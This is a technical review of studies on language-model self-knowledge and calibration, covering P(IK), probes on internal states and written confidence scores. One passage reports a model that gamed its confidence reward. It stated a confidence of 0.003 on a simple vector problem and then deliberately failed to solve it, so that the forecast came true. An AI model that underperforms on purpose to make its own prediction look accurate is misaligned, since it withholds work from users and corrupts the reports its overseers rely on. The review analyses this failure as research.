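A model can use the answer in setting its confidence and still judge that answer poorly. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) had models rate different answers to the same question. On average, they gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer from another model. When a model had answered the question wrongly itself, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. These differences would be zero if confidence depended only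 on the question, but they are small enough that the question could still account for most of a model's confidence. Lin and colleagues report no such test for GPT-3.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They read the prediction from a probe before the model answered, rather than having the model write it out. One training set, much like CalibratedMath, combined addition, subtraction and multiplication with three sizes of number to make nine categories. The researchers kept the easiest multiplications for testing.

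They compared each prediction with the model's accuracy, meaning the probability it gave to the right option, and with its output consistency. Consistency measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities over the $M$ options. A model that always chooses the same wrong option has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

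On the held-out multiplications, the predictions of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When the researchers trained it on medical questions and tested it on unfamiliar medical topics, its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The same was true of models trained on arithmetic and tested on science and medicine.

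Yax and colleagues conclude that a model learns its success rate on familiar kinds of question much as an outside observer could, and relies on a signal from its own state when the questions are unfamiliar. That signal misses errors the model makes consistently. On many of the medical questions, Qwen3.5 reliably chose a wrong option, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance.

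GPT-3 may have combined the two in a similar way, but consistency alone cannot explain its results. When a question has dozens of right answers, a model can spread its probability across them, which lowers its consistency. But GPT-3's average confidence rose on the Multi-answer questions, so it must have used other information there. Having learned that naming a number below 100 is generally easy would have been enough.

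## How was a model trained to predict whether it knows an answer?

GPT-3 judged an answer it had already given, so an implausible answer could lower its confidence. For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues set a model the harder task of estimating its chance of being right from the question alone. A system could use this estimate to decide whether to look something up or pass the question to a stronger model before trying to answer.

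The four models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They had been trained only to predict text, with no further training as assistants. Most of the published results are for the largest model.

### Thirty attempts at every question

The main training questions came from TriviaQA, the collection that Mielke and colleagues had used for BlenderBot. The model answered each question 30 times at temperature 1, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities. GPT-3 had answered each sum only once. A program marked the answers by comparing text, so every prompt began with ten other trivia questions and their answers to show the model the right format.

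These marks became the labels. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Because Kadavath and colleagues trained with log loss, the target was in effect the share of right answers, 67% in this example. Each question therefore had its own target, unlike in the GPT-3 study.

The targets are approximate because each is based on only 30 sampled answers. If the model's long-run success rate on a question is 67%, the share of correct answers in a sample of 30 has a standard error of about nine percentage points. To cope with this noise, the researchers used an unusually large batch for each update to the model: 7,680 copies of questions, equivalent to 30 copies each of 256 questions.

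The prediction, called P(IK), comes from a value head, an extra output added to the model alongside the one that predicts the next token. The head produces a number at every token, but the researchers trained it only at the last token of the question and read P(IK) there. This number is separate from the text the model writes, so someone chatting with the model would not see it.

Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the value head. Fine-tuning can change what the model computes, so good predictions are harder to interpret than those of a probe on an unchanged model.

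The researchers also trained the model to give its confidence in writing, answering "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They had hoped that a few solved examples in the prompt would help this version on unfamiliar tasks. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they set it aside without publishing figures, though they thought it worth returning to.

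### Does a lucky guess count as knowing?

Owain Evans, who co-wrote the GPT-3 study, pointed out that a model can get a high label by guessing, as Kadavath and colleagues report in a footnote. Suppose the question is to name a composite number (one that is the product of two smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. There are 74, so a model that doesn't know what "composite" means and picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, and its label will be close to 0.75.

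The 0.75 is an accurate forecast of how often the model will be right, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model probably knows the answer, because the label doesn't distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses. The problem is small for most trivia questions, since a model rarely guesses a name or date correctly by chance. It is larger for questions that accept many answers, like those in the Multi-answer group of the GPT-3 study. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to decide whether to rely on an answer, but it does matter for the claim that a model has learned to recognize its own knowledge.

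A model that knows an answer should keep repeating it, so Kadavath and colleagues tested whether variation among a model's answers shows what it knows. They sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated their entropy, or spread. On trivia, answers tended to vary less on questions the model got right. On a set of programming problems, however, the measure became less reliable as models got larger, because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. The P(IK) labels do not have this weakness, because they depend only on how many answers are correct.

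The training target is the share of sampled answers that were right, but the researchers scored P(IK) against a yes-or-no label, which counts a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. Even a P(IK) that matched its training target perfectly would therefore not get a Brier score of zero. For example, if 18 of 30 answers are right and P(IK) is 60%, the prediction matches the target exactly, but the Brier score compares it with 1 and gives an error of $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

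Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, compare the prediction with the share of the model's answers to a question that are correct, which they estimate from 100 sampled answers. They call agreement with this share capability calibration, to distinguish it from calibration on one particular answer. Scoring against the share removes the randomness in whether a single answer is correct. For a question that a model gets right 60% of the time, that randomness alone adds 0.24 to the expected Brier score.

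The share of right answers can also be used to calculate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which a verdict on one answer can't provide. If the success rate is $\mu$, that chance is $1-(1-\mu)^k$. A model with a 20% success rate on a question will usually fail on a single try, but 16 tries will include a right answer 97% of the time. Yang and colleagues used probes to predict this chance for competition maths problems. At 64 attempts, the squared error for the open model gpt-oss-20b was 0.003. Knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was right, and treating that as the success rate, would have given an error of 0.044.

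### From trivia to other tasks

After training P(IK) only on trivia, Kadavath and colleagues tested it on four other kinds of question. The arithmetic questions range from 4 + 9 to 622 × 363 − 596. In LAMBADA, the model supplies the missing last word of a story passage. In one passage, a man phones Alan on behalf of a deaf woman called Gloria, and the text ends "Hi, Alan, this is ____". In the Python set, the model completes functions taken from public code, and the original authors' tests check whether the code works. In GSM8K, the school maths problems, the model wrote out its reasoning before the final answer.

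The researchers then trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python together, and kept GSM8K for testing. The scores below are for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing words (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
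| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and also separated known from unknown questions well.

A prediction can rank questions well and still be badly calibrated. For example, a model that can do half of a set of sums might have a P(IK) of 40% for every sum it can do and 10% for every sum it can't. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1. But each sum it can do adds $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to the Brier total and each of the others adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$, for an average of 0.185. After training on trivia, the real P(IK) had a Brier score of 0.194 on arithmetic. It was also mostly underconfident on new tasks, and training on arithmetic lowered the score to 0.042.

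The AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic is less impressive than it looks. A program generated the problems in 19 types, which differ in operation and number of digits, so a rule such as "long multiplications are hard" would already rank many of them correctly. Lin and colleagues compared GPT-3 with such a rule, but Kadavath and colleagues did not compare P(IK) with one.

On LAMBADA, P(IK) did worse than no information at all. Always saying 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25. A score of 0.431 requires predictions that are often far out on the wrong side. After training on trivia, P(IK) was low for nearly every passage, including many that the model could complete. If it had been exactly 20% throughout, for instance, a score of 0.431 would mean that the model knew the missing word about 65% of the time:

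$$0.65 \times 0.8^2 + 0.35 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.43$$

The distribution of predictions is not public, but the Brier score of 0.431 is enough to set a minimum for the calibration error. The base-rate variance can be at most 0.25, and resolution can only lower the score, so the mean squared gap between P(IK) and the actual frequency of known questions was at least $0.431 - 0.25 = 0.181$. This corresponds to a typical gap of at least 42 percentage points. Training on LAMBADA itself removed most of this gap.

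Brier scores cannot be compared across rows because the model's accuracy differs by task. Kadavath and colleagues warn that the GSM8K scores in particular look better than they should, because the model fails most of those problems and so low predictions score well.

GSM8K is the only row in which the questions are new to both versions. Training on four tasks instead of only trivia raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752, so some of what P(IK) learned from the other tasks carried over, though those tasks included arithmetic, which the GSM8K problems require. Calibration also improved, but the version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on GSM8K, and the version trained on four tasks was overconfident. On new questions, the level of confidence was less reliable than the ranking, as with GPT-3's percentages.

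### Larger models and open ones

P(IK) generally transferred better to new tasks in larger models. When Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia alone, the AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python tended to rise with the number of parameters. Calibration also improved with size, and the smallest models were worse calibrated even on trivia. They tested only the largest model on GSM8K because the problems were so hard.

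However, the test differed somewhat between model sizes, because each model knows the answers to different questions. P(IK) can be cruder for a model that can add only single digits than for one that fails only on long multiplication.

Other researchers could not rerun the experiment, because the models were private and Kadavath and colleagues released no code. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran a similar one on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They did not fine-tune the models. They recorded each model's internal state $h$ at the end of a question and averaged the states separately for questions it went on to get right ($\mu_{\text{right}}$) and wrong ($\mu_{\text{wrong}}$). The difference $w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$ gives a direction, and the score of a new question is its position along that direction:

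$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{right}} + \mu_{\text{wrong}})$$

The score ranks questions but is not a probability, so only its AUROC can be compared with that of P(IK). Both predictors in the table below were trained only on TriviaQA. The two arithmetic sets differ, and the models answered GSM8K in different ways.

| Test questions | P(IK), 52 billion parameters | Direction in six open models |
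|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Similarly, a predictor trained on trivia does well on simple sums but performs close to chance on maths word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that models may represent their chances of success differently for factual recall and mathematical reasoning. Since the predictor does well on simple sums, the distinction is probably between questions that a model can answer in one step and problems that it must work through.

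This experiment also reduces the worry about fine-tuning, because the models were unchanged and the direction was easy to find. As few as 160 questions gave a robust result, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. The signal was probably already prominent, since such a simple method could extract it from so few examples.

Size helped less consistently than in the earlier study. The largest open model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had the best AUROC on trivia and on questions about Olympic medals (0.77, against 0.59 to 0.68 for the others). But it was second worst at predicting whether it would know when a notable person was born, and it scored exactly at chance on GSM8K.

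Some individual cases suggest that the score may partly reflect how familiar a name is. Several models sometimes wrote "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer, and those questions had very low scores. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring right answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Familiarity is a good guide to whether a model knows someone's birth year, but it doesn't reveal a single-digit error. One of Mistral 7B's high-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

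### When the model reasons before answering

Success is harder to predict from the question alone when a model reasons at length before answering, because the outcome depends on reasoning it has not yet done. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on maths problems to predict success before generation. They tested gpt-oss-20b at three reasoning settings. From the lowest to the highest, the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

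These AUROC figures average three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems. At the highest setting, the model missed two of those 30, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked those two problems. But the trend also appears on a set of 2,975 competition problems, where the correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

A probe with one hidden layer recovered much of the lost AUROC, reaching 0.76 at the highest setting. On the competition problems, the same kind of probe did worse than the linear one, with a correlation of only 0.11. It is therefore unclear whether longer reasoning removes the signal or makes it harder for a simple probe to detect.

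Imperfect predictions were still good enough to save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five models or reasoning settings and sent each problem to the one with the best balance between predicted success and cost:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \bigl(\hat p_i - \lambda \hat c_i\bigr)$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the predicted chance of success, $\hat c_i$ is the expected cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. This method matched the most expensive option's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost on one set of competition problems. The decision has to come before the answer, so a written answer could not provide the same saving.

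### Adding a document or a hint

The training prompts for P(IK) contained no reference material on the question. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) would rise when the prompt contained the answer. In their example, the largest model's P(IK) was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" It rose to 78% when they put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

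They repeated this on TriviaQA, whose questions come with relevant articles. Adding the article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones. They suggest that the answer is easier to find in a short article. They also cut the longest articles to 7,000 tokens, which could have removed the answer and may have contributed to the difference.

The articles were all relevant, so this test doesn't show whether P(IK) depended on finding the answer or went up whenever the prompt included background reading. A second test, using GSM8K problems, compared helpful hints with unhelpful ones.

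In one of these problems, four pupils together need 400 points to earn a class trip. The full hint calculates each pupil's points, adds them up to 255 and concludes that the class is 145 short. The researchers cut such hints off at various points and found that P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of the hint. It rose more steadily in the version trained on four tasks than in the one trained only on trivia.

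Kadavath and colleagues then used the four-task version to compare these good hints with bad and irrelevant ones. Bad hints were the model's incorrect attempts at the same problem, and irrelevant hints were for a different problem. P(IK) was lower with bad hints than with good ones, although they say the bad hints partly fooled the model. Irrelevant hints lowered P(IK), so adding text did not always raise it.

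The bad hints were the hardest case because they were on topic, looked like a solution and ended in a number. The only sign that they were wrong was a mistake in the working, which the same model had made. Even partial resistance to them suggests that P(IK) responded to whether the reasoning was sound.

Both tests measured how much P(IK) changed, but not how much the model's accuracy changed. A careful reader of the rodeo article would almost certainly answer correctly, so a P(IK) of 78% may have been too low for a model given the article. A bad hint might lead the model to copy a wrong answer to a problem it could otherwise solve, in which case P(IK) should be lower than with no hint. The results show that P(IK) moved in a sensible direction, but not that it was calibrated.

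*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) tested the accuracy and written confidence of models given ten retrieved documents at a time. The models were very well calibrated when one of the ten was helpful. When none was, accuracy fell and calibration was worse than with no documents.

In *NOVA* (2026), models received the correct passage either alone or with two useless passages. Adding the useless passages raised the models' average stated confidence, even when those passages had nothing to do with the question. Irrelevant text affected P(IK) differently, but the two results do not directly conflict, because the *NOVA* prompts still contained the correct passage, whereas a model given an irrelevant hint in the P(IK) study had no help. Still, P(IK)'s good results with irrelevant hints may not carry over to models that state their confidence in words.

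### Writing the number before the answer

Without training, models tend to be too optimistic when they state their chances of success in advance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked a range of models for their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before they attempted any of them. Every model overestimated its success rate. On unfamiliar tasks, P(IK) had mostly been too low.

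Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, returned to the written version that the Anthropic researchers had abandoned, using reinforcement learning. Their models write a confidence score and then an answer. During training, a model produces several such responses to each question. The reward for the confidence score $s$ is

$$-(s - \hat p)^2$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of those responses with a right answer. This is the same target as for P(IK), except that it changes as the model improves. The answer earns a separate reward for being correct.

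The separate rewards matter because a model that produces both the forecast and the answer can make a low forecast accurate by answering badly. Li and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to answer well and then rewarded only its confidence scores. Given a simple problem about parallel vectors, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and then wrote that it needed more context, which made the forecast accurate but left the problem unsolved. The P(IK) experiment prevented this because the model had produced its 30 answers before the training began.

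In some conditions, the confidence the model writes stops depending on the question. Finlay and colleagues found nearly constant confidence on maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.508, in a simplified copy of this method that used one combined reward. They attribute a similar collapse in their own system to training that compares responses to the same question with each other. These responses all share one target for the confidence written before the answer. If the model writes nearly the same number each time, the rewards for confidence barely differ, so it learns little from them. The correctness of the answers varies much more and dominates the training.

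To fix this, the researchers first trained only the early number, for 400 of 500 steps in the smaller of two models and 100 in the larger. They also had the models write a second number after answering, trained on whether that answer was right. On unfamiliar questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's second number was on average 5 points higher than its first when the answer was right and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong. The model learned something from seeing its own work, but the adjustments were small.

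Li and colleagues compared their written scores with a small network that reads the internal states of an unchanged model, which is more similar to the value head. Both methods learned only from maths problems, using two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model and method | Maths (AUROC / ECE) | Code (AUROC / ECE) | Factual questions (AUROC / ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, network on internal states | 0.84 / 0.11 | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.64 / 0.29 |
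| 3 billion, written score | 0.88 / 0.09 | 0.67 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.14 |
| 7 billion, network on internal states | 0.84 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.21 |
| 7 billion, written score | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.72 / 0.16 | 0.69 / 0.26 |

On new tasks, the written score ranked questions better than the network did in every case, and it was better calibrated in all but one. The largest calibration error in the table, 0.71, was on code problems. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 77% of them, so an error that large means the network gave very low probabilities to problems the model could mostly solve. P(IK) failed in a similar way on LAMBADA. On familiar maths, though, the network ranked questions better than the larger model's written score did.

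The best form also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues asked three models, without fine-tuning them, to write down their chances of answering correctly, then corrected the numbers with a curve fitted to training questions. On trivia, gpt-oss-20b's corrected numbers had a mean squared error of 0.081, against 0.103 for a probe. For Qwen3-8B the probe did better, with an error of 0.116 against 0.166 for the written numbers. The early failure of the written version of P(IK) may therefore be due more to the models of 2022 than to putting the number into words.

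Li and colleagues argue that separate predictors transfer poorly because their labels are fixed. In their view, a predictor trained on a fixed record of right and wrong answers can learn superficial patterns, such as how difficult a problem looks, without learning the model's own uncertainty. The labels for P(IK) were fixed in the same way.

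## Do these predictions describe the model or the question?

A model could predict its own success by detecting something about itself, such as whether it can recall a particular fact, or by learning which questions are generally hard. Kadavath and colleagues raise this problem in a footnote to their claim that P(IK) is "really a question about the model".

Psychologists make the same distinction for people. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) asked students general-knowledge questions and compared each student's feeling of knowing with how hard the question was for people in general.

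Neither of the other two early studies settled whether the predictions describe the model or the question. BERT predicted BlenderBot's errors without access to BlenderBot's internal states, and GPT-3 may have used more information about a question's difficulty than the regression on digits and operations did. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that lower confidence on hard-looking questions can make a model more reliable without any self-knowledge, so reliability alone doesn't support the claims about honesty.

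### Why good calibration can't settle it

Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 questions, and two forecasters predict which ones X will get right. One forecaster knows only how hard each question is, and the other knows exactly what X has learned.

| Questions | Forecast from difficulty | Forecast from self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 40 that both models get right | 100% | 100% |
| 10 that only X gets right | 50% | 100% |
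| 10 that only Y gets right | 50% | 0% |
| 40 that both models get wrong | 0% | 0% |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Over all 100 questions, the difficulty forecast has an AUROC of 0.98 and the other has an AUROC of 1, a difference that would be easy to miss in a real experiment. On the 20 contested questions, which only one of the two models gets right, the AUROCs are 0.5 and 1. The difficulty forecast would work equally well for Y.

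For real models, predicting a model's success differs little from predicting a question's difficulty, because models tend to do badly on the same things. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared 12 models and estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's success from subject to subject was specific to that model. A predictor could be very good without capturing any of this model-specific variation.

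### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) on questions where the performance of two models, A and B, differed. The models had the same design and 12 billion parameters each. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality text collection, and the other on a single copy of that collection mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers then trained each model to predict P(IK) on trivia, using labels based on its own answers.

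The models mostly succeeded and failed on the same test questions, but there were 650 that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

| Contested questions | Mean P(IK) from model A | Mean P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 answered correctly by A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 answered correctly by B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave the higher average P(IK) to the group of questions that it got right, so P(IK) must contain some information specific to the model. If it measured only general difficulty, both models would give the higher average to the same group. The gaps are also unlikely to be due to chance. The study doesn't report how much the P(IK) values varied, but even the largest possible variation would give each gap a standard error of about 0.026, less than half the gap.

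The gaps are small, though, at 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. Perfect self-knowledge would have produced a gap of 1. Both models also gave an average P(IK) below 50% to questions they had answered correctly.

This experiment can't show where the model-specific information came from. The labels record which questions each model got right, so training on them could teach P(IK) that B is good at, say, questions about television. Anyone with B's results could learn the same thing without access to B's memory.

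### Training each model on the other's record

Kadavath and colleagues trained each of the two original models to predict both its own record of right and wrong answers and the other model's, which produced four predictors. This separated the effect of the model from the effect of the record it was trained on. If a model has information about its own knowledge that the other lacks, it should learn to predict its own record better than the other model does.

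| | Predicting A's record (AUROC / Brier) | Predicting B's record (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.8633 / 0.1491 | 0.8460 / 0.1582 |
| Starting from B | 0.8631 / 0.1497 | 0.8717 / 0.1443 |

When fine-tuned to predict B's record, B clearly did better than A, but the two models did equally well at predicting A's record. Kadavath and colleagues call the results "mixed but encouraging".

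One possible reason for the mixed result is that B was a better starting point in general. To remove that effect, let $S_{XY}$ be the AUROC of a predictor that starts from model $X$ and predicts the record of model $Y$. The average home advantage is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(S_{AA} - S_{BA}) + (S_{BB} - S_{AB})\bigr]$$

Any general superiority of B lowers the first difference and raises the second by the same amount, so it cancels when we average them. For these two models, $h = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.0002 + 0.0257) \approx 0.013$. B's general superiority is half the gap between the two differences, which is also about 0.013. The two effects nearly cancel on A's record and add up on B's. These numbers are consistent with both models having a small home advantage, but one score per combination and no margins of error are not enough to confirm it.

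### Llama and Qwen predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran a similar crossed experiment on newer models in *Generalized Correctness Models*, first posted in September 2025, and reached a more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (72 billion) to predict whether a named model would correctly answer a question from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. As with P(IK), the predictors received only the question.

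Llama predicted its own success or failure correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they will be right. These two percentages are weak evidence for that. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done just as well.

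The AUROCs are more informative, since a constant prediction would score 0.5. The table below compares them with those of Kadavath and colleagues. It also includes two pairs of smaller models that Xiao and colleagues tested. The last column applies the formula for $h$ to the published scores.

| Pair of models | First model's record (predicted by itself / by the other) | Second model's record (predicted by itself / by the other) | Average home advantage |
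|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (2022) | 0.863 / 0.863 | 0.872 / 0.846 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B | 0.747 / 0.753 | 0.763 / 0.732 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 0.728 / 0.703 | 0.730 / 0.737 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 0.756 / 0.714 | 0.719 / 0.751 | 0.005 |

The two studies' results differ much less than their conclusions. Their main experiments found the same home advantage, which one team considered encouraging and the other treated as no advantage. All four values are positive, but each AUROC in the newer study has a standard error of around 0.01, so none of that study's three pairs would be convincing alone.

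When Xiao and colleagues also showed the predictors the answer, the home advantage disappeared. Qwen judged Llama's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama judged its own at 0.788. Qwen was also better on its own answers, 0.838 against 0.784, but by a smaller margin, so $h$ was about −0.02. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead to its greater knowledge, which helps it check answers. Another possible cause of the negative home advantage is that a model usually finds its own wrong answers plausible. GPT-3 also judged its own answers, so it may have had the same difficulty.

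### Learning from eight models' records

If models mostly find the same questions hard, one model's record should help predict another's. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 8B on the combined records of eight models. It predicted Llama 3.1 8B's success from the question alone with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.735 for a predictor trained only on Llama's record.

That improvement of 0.046 is more than three times the largest home advantage in the table. Part of it comes from training the combined predictor on eight times as many examples. In a version of the test that included the answers, Xiao and colleagues let both predictors train until they stopped improving, and the combined predictor's lead fell from 0.033 to 0.018.

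Without the name of the model being predicted, the combined predictor still had the question and the chosen option, and its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what it had learned therefore applied to all eight models.

A model's own behavior can also indicate how hard a problem is in general. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, reworded maths problems in seven ways and measured how often a model's answer changed. They compared this with the share of other models that got each problem wrong. The correlation was about 0.5, and nearly as high when they included only problems the model had solved. So even among problems a model can solve, those where its answer changes more often tend to be ones that more of the other models get wrong.

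What is hard for language models in general differs from what is hard for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict both a model's own success rate on competition problems and the problems' difficulty scores, which were based on students' results. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the student-based scores did. They describe this as a model-specific notion of difficulty. But they compared the model's difficulty only with people's, so the probe could have learned what is hard for language models in general.

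### Looking only where models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argued in *Masked by Consensus* (April 2026) that earlier experiments could have missed real self-knowledge because models so often get the same questions right or wrong. In their data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Suppose Llama has an internal signal of whether it can recall a fact. A predictor that uses this signal to guess whether Qwen will succeed will be right most of the time, because Qwen usually succeeds where Llama does. Qwen then seems to have no advantage in predicting itself, even if it has self-knowledge too.

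They used Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict each model's success from its internal state at the end of the question. They also trained probes to predict the same labels from the other two models' internal states, and tried an embedding model, which represents text but doesn't answer questions. Unlike in the P(IK) experiment, they didn't change the models themselves.

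On the full sets of questions, the outside probes generally did as well as a model's own. The researchers then scored the same probes on only the contested questions, where one model succeeded and the other failed. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because an outside probe could then have predicted its own model's result and reversed it to get the other's.

On three sets of factual questions, each model's own probe now did better than any outside probe, in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was about 5%, but this is not five percentage points of accuracy. It is the share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the model's own probe covered:

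$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

The raw improvements were much smaller. They ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in a version of the test that also allowed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as an outsider, and seven of the nine were statistically significant.

Dividing the raw improvement by the share of the gap closed gives the size of the gap, which in turn gives the scores. Gemma's improvement of 0.034 on TriviaQA closed 6.8% of the gap, so the gap was 0.50. The best outside probe scored about 0.50, the same as guessing, and Gemma's own probe scored about 0.53. Over all nine combinations, the models' own probes scored between about 0.50 and 0.57. These scores are averages over layers of the network, and at the best single layer they reach about 0.59.

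Even the improvement of 0.015 to 0.034 may overstate how much information a model's internal states contain about its own success. If an outside probe has picked up a signal of its own model's success, that signal predicts the wrong result on every contested question, which lowers the outside score and widens the gap. The gap is still evidence that the models' internal states contain model-specific information, but part of it would then come from the outside probe's wrong predictions.

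Ashuach and colleagues found no such advantage in maths. On competition problems (MATH), own and outside probes performed about equally well at every depth of the network. On school problems (GSM1K), outside probes usually did better, though each contested set had only 142 to 216 problems.

The difference between facts and maths makes sense if the private signal comes from memory. Whether a model has retained a fact depends on its training data, including how often the fact appeared, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on its structure, which any model can get from the question. On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits a signal that develops as the model retrieves a fact.

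Much of the overall signal seems to come from familiarity with names and topics. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their lead over guessing on the factual sets but did no better than guessing on GSM1K.

### Do the 2022 and 2026 tests agree?

The averages that Kadavath and colleagues reported agree well with the newer result. Both tests asked how well a model's own signal separates the contested questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. The 2022 study reported this as a gap in average P(IK), but a gap $d$ can be converted to an approximate AUROC if the P(IK) values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups:

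$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread $\sigma$ isn't public, but if it is 0.3, the gaps of 0.055 and 0.068 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.55 and 0.56, both within the range of 0.50 to 0.57 that the 2026 figures imply.

The crossed-training results agree less well. If shared difficulty had hidden A's home advantage, the advantage should have appeared on questions where the models differed. Kadavath and colleagues tried limiting the comparison to those questions and found similar results, though they published no figures. Their two models had the same design and were trained on some of the same text, so A and B may have resembled each other more than Llama and Gemma do. They also fine-tuned the whole network, which gives one model more opportunity to learn the other's strengths than a linear probe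 does. Noise in a single training run could also have hidden an advantage this small.

Together, the experiments support a small amount of self-knowledge about facts, which improves AUROC by roughly 0.01 to 0.03 over another model trained on the same record. P(IK) had an AUROC of about 0.86 on trivia, but another model could have achieved nearly all of that improvement over guessing. There is no comparable evidence for maths.

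### Self-knowledge in the model's own words

These experiments read predictions from probes, value heads or token probabilities after training. When a model without such training states its confidence in words, that confidence appears to contain even less information about that particular model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in a set. For every pair of models, Moran and Whiting checked whether the more confident one was also more likely to succeed.

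Their measure is 0 if differences in confidence and success are unrelated, and 1 if they always match. On factual questions it averaged 0.037, and the effect vanished when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy. Other models' replies often predicted a model's success better than its own replies did. They asked Claude 3 Haiku 20 times per factual question whether it could answer, and its replies predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.622. The average yes-or-no reply of all the models, each asked about itself, predicted Haiku's success with an AUROC of 0.750. The group has an advantage because averaging cancels out individual errors, but a model with much self-knowledge should have been able to overcome it.

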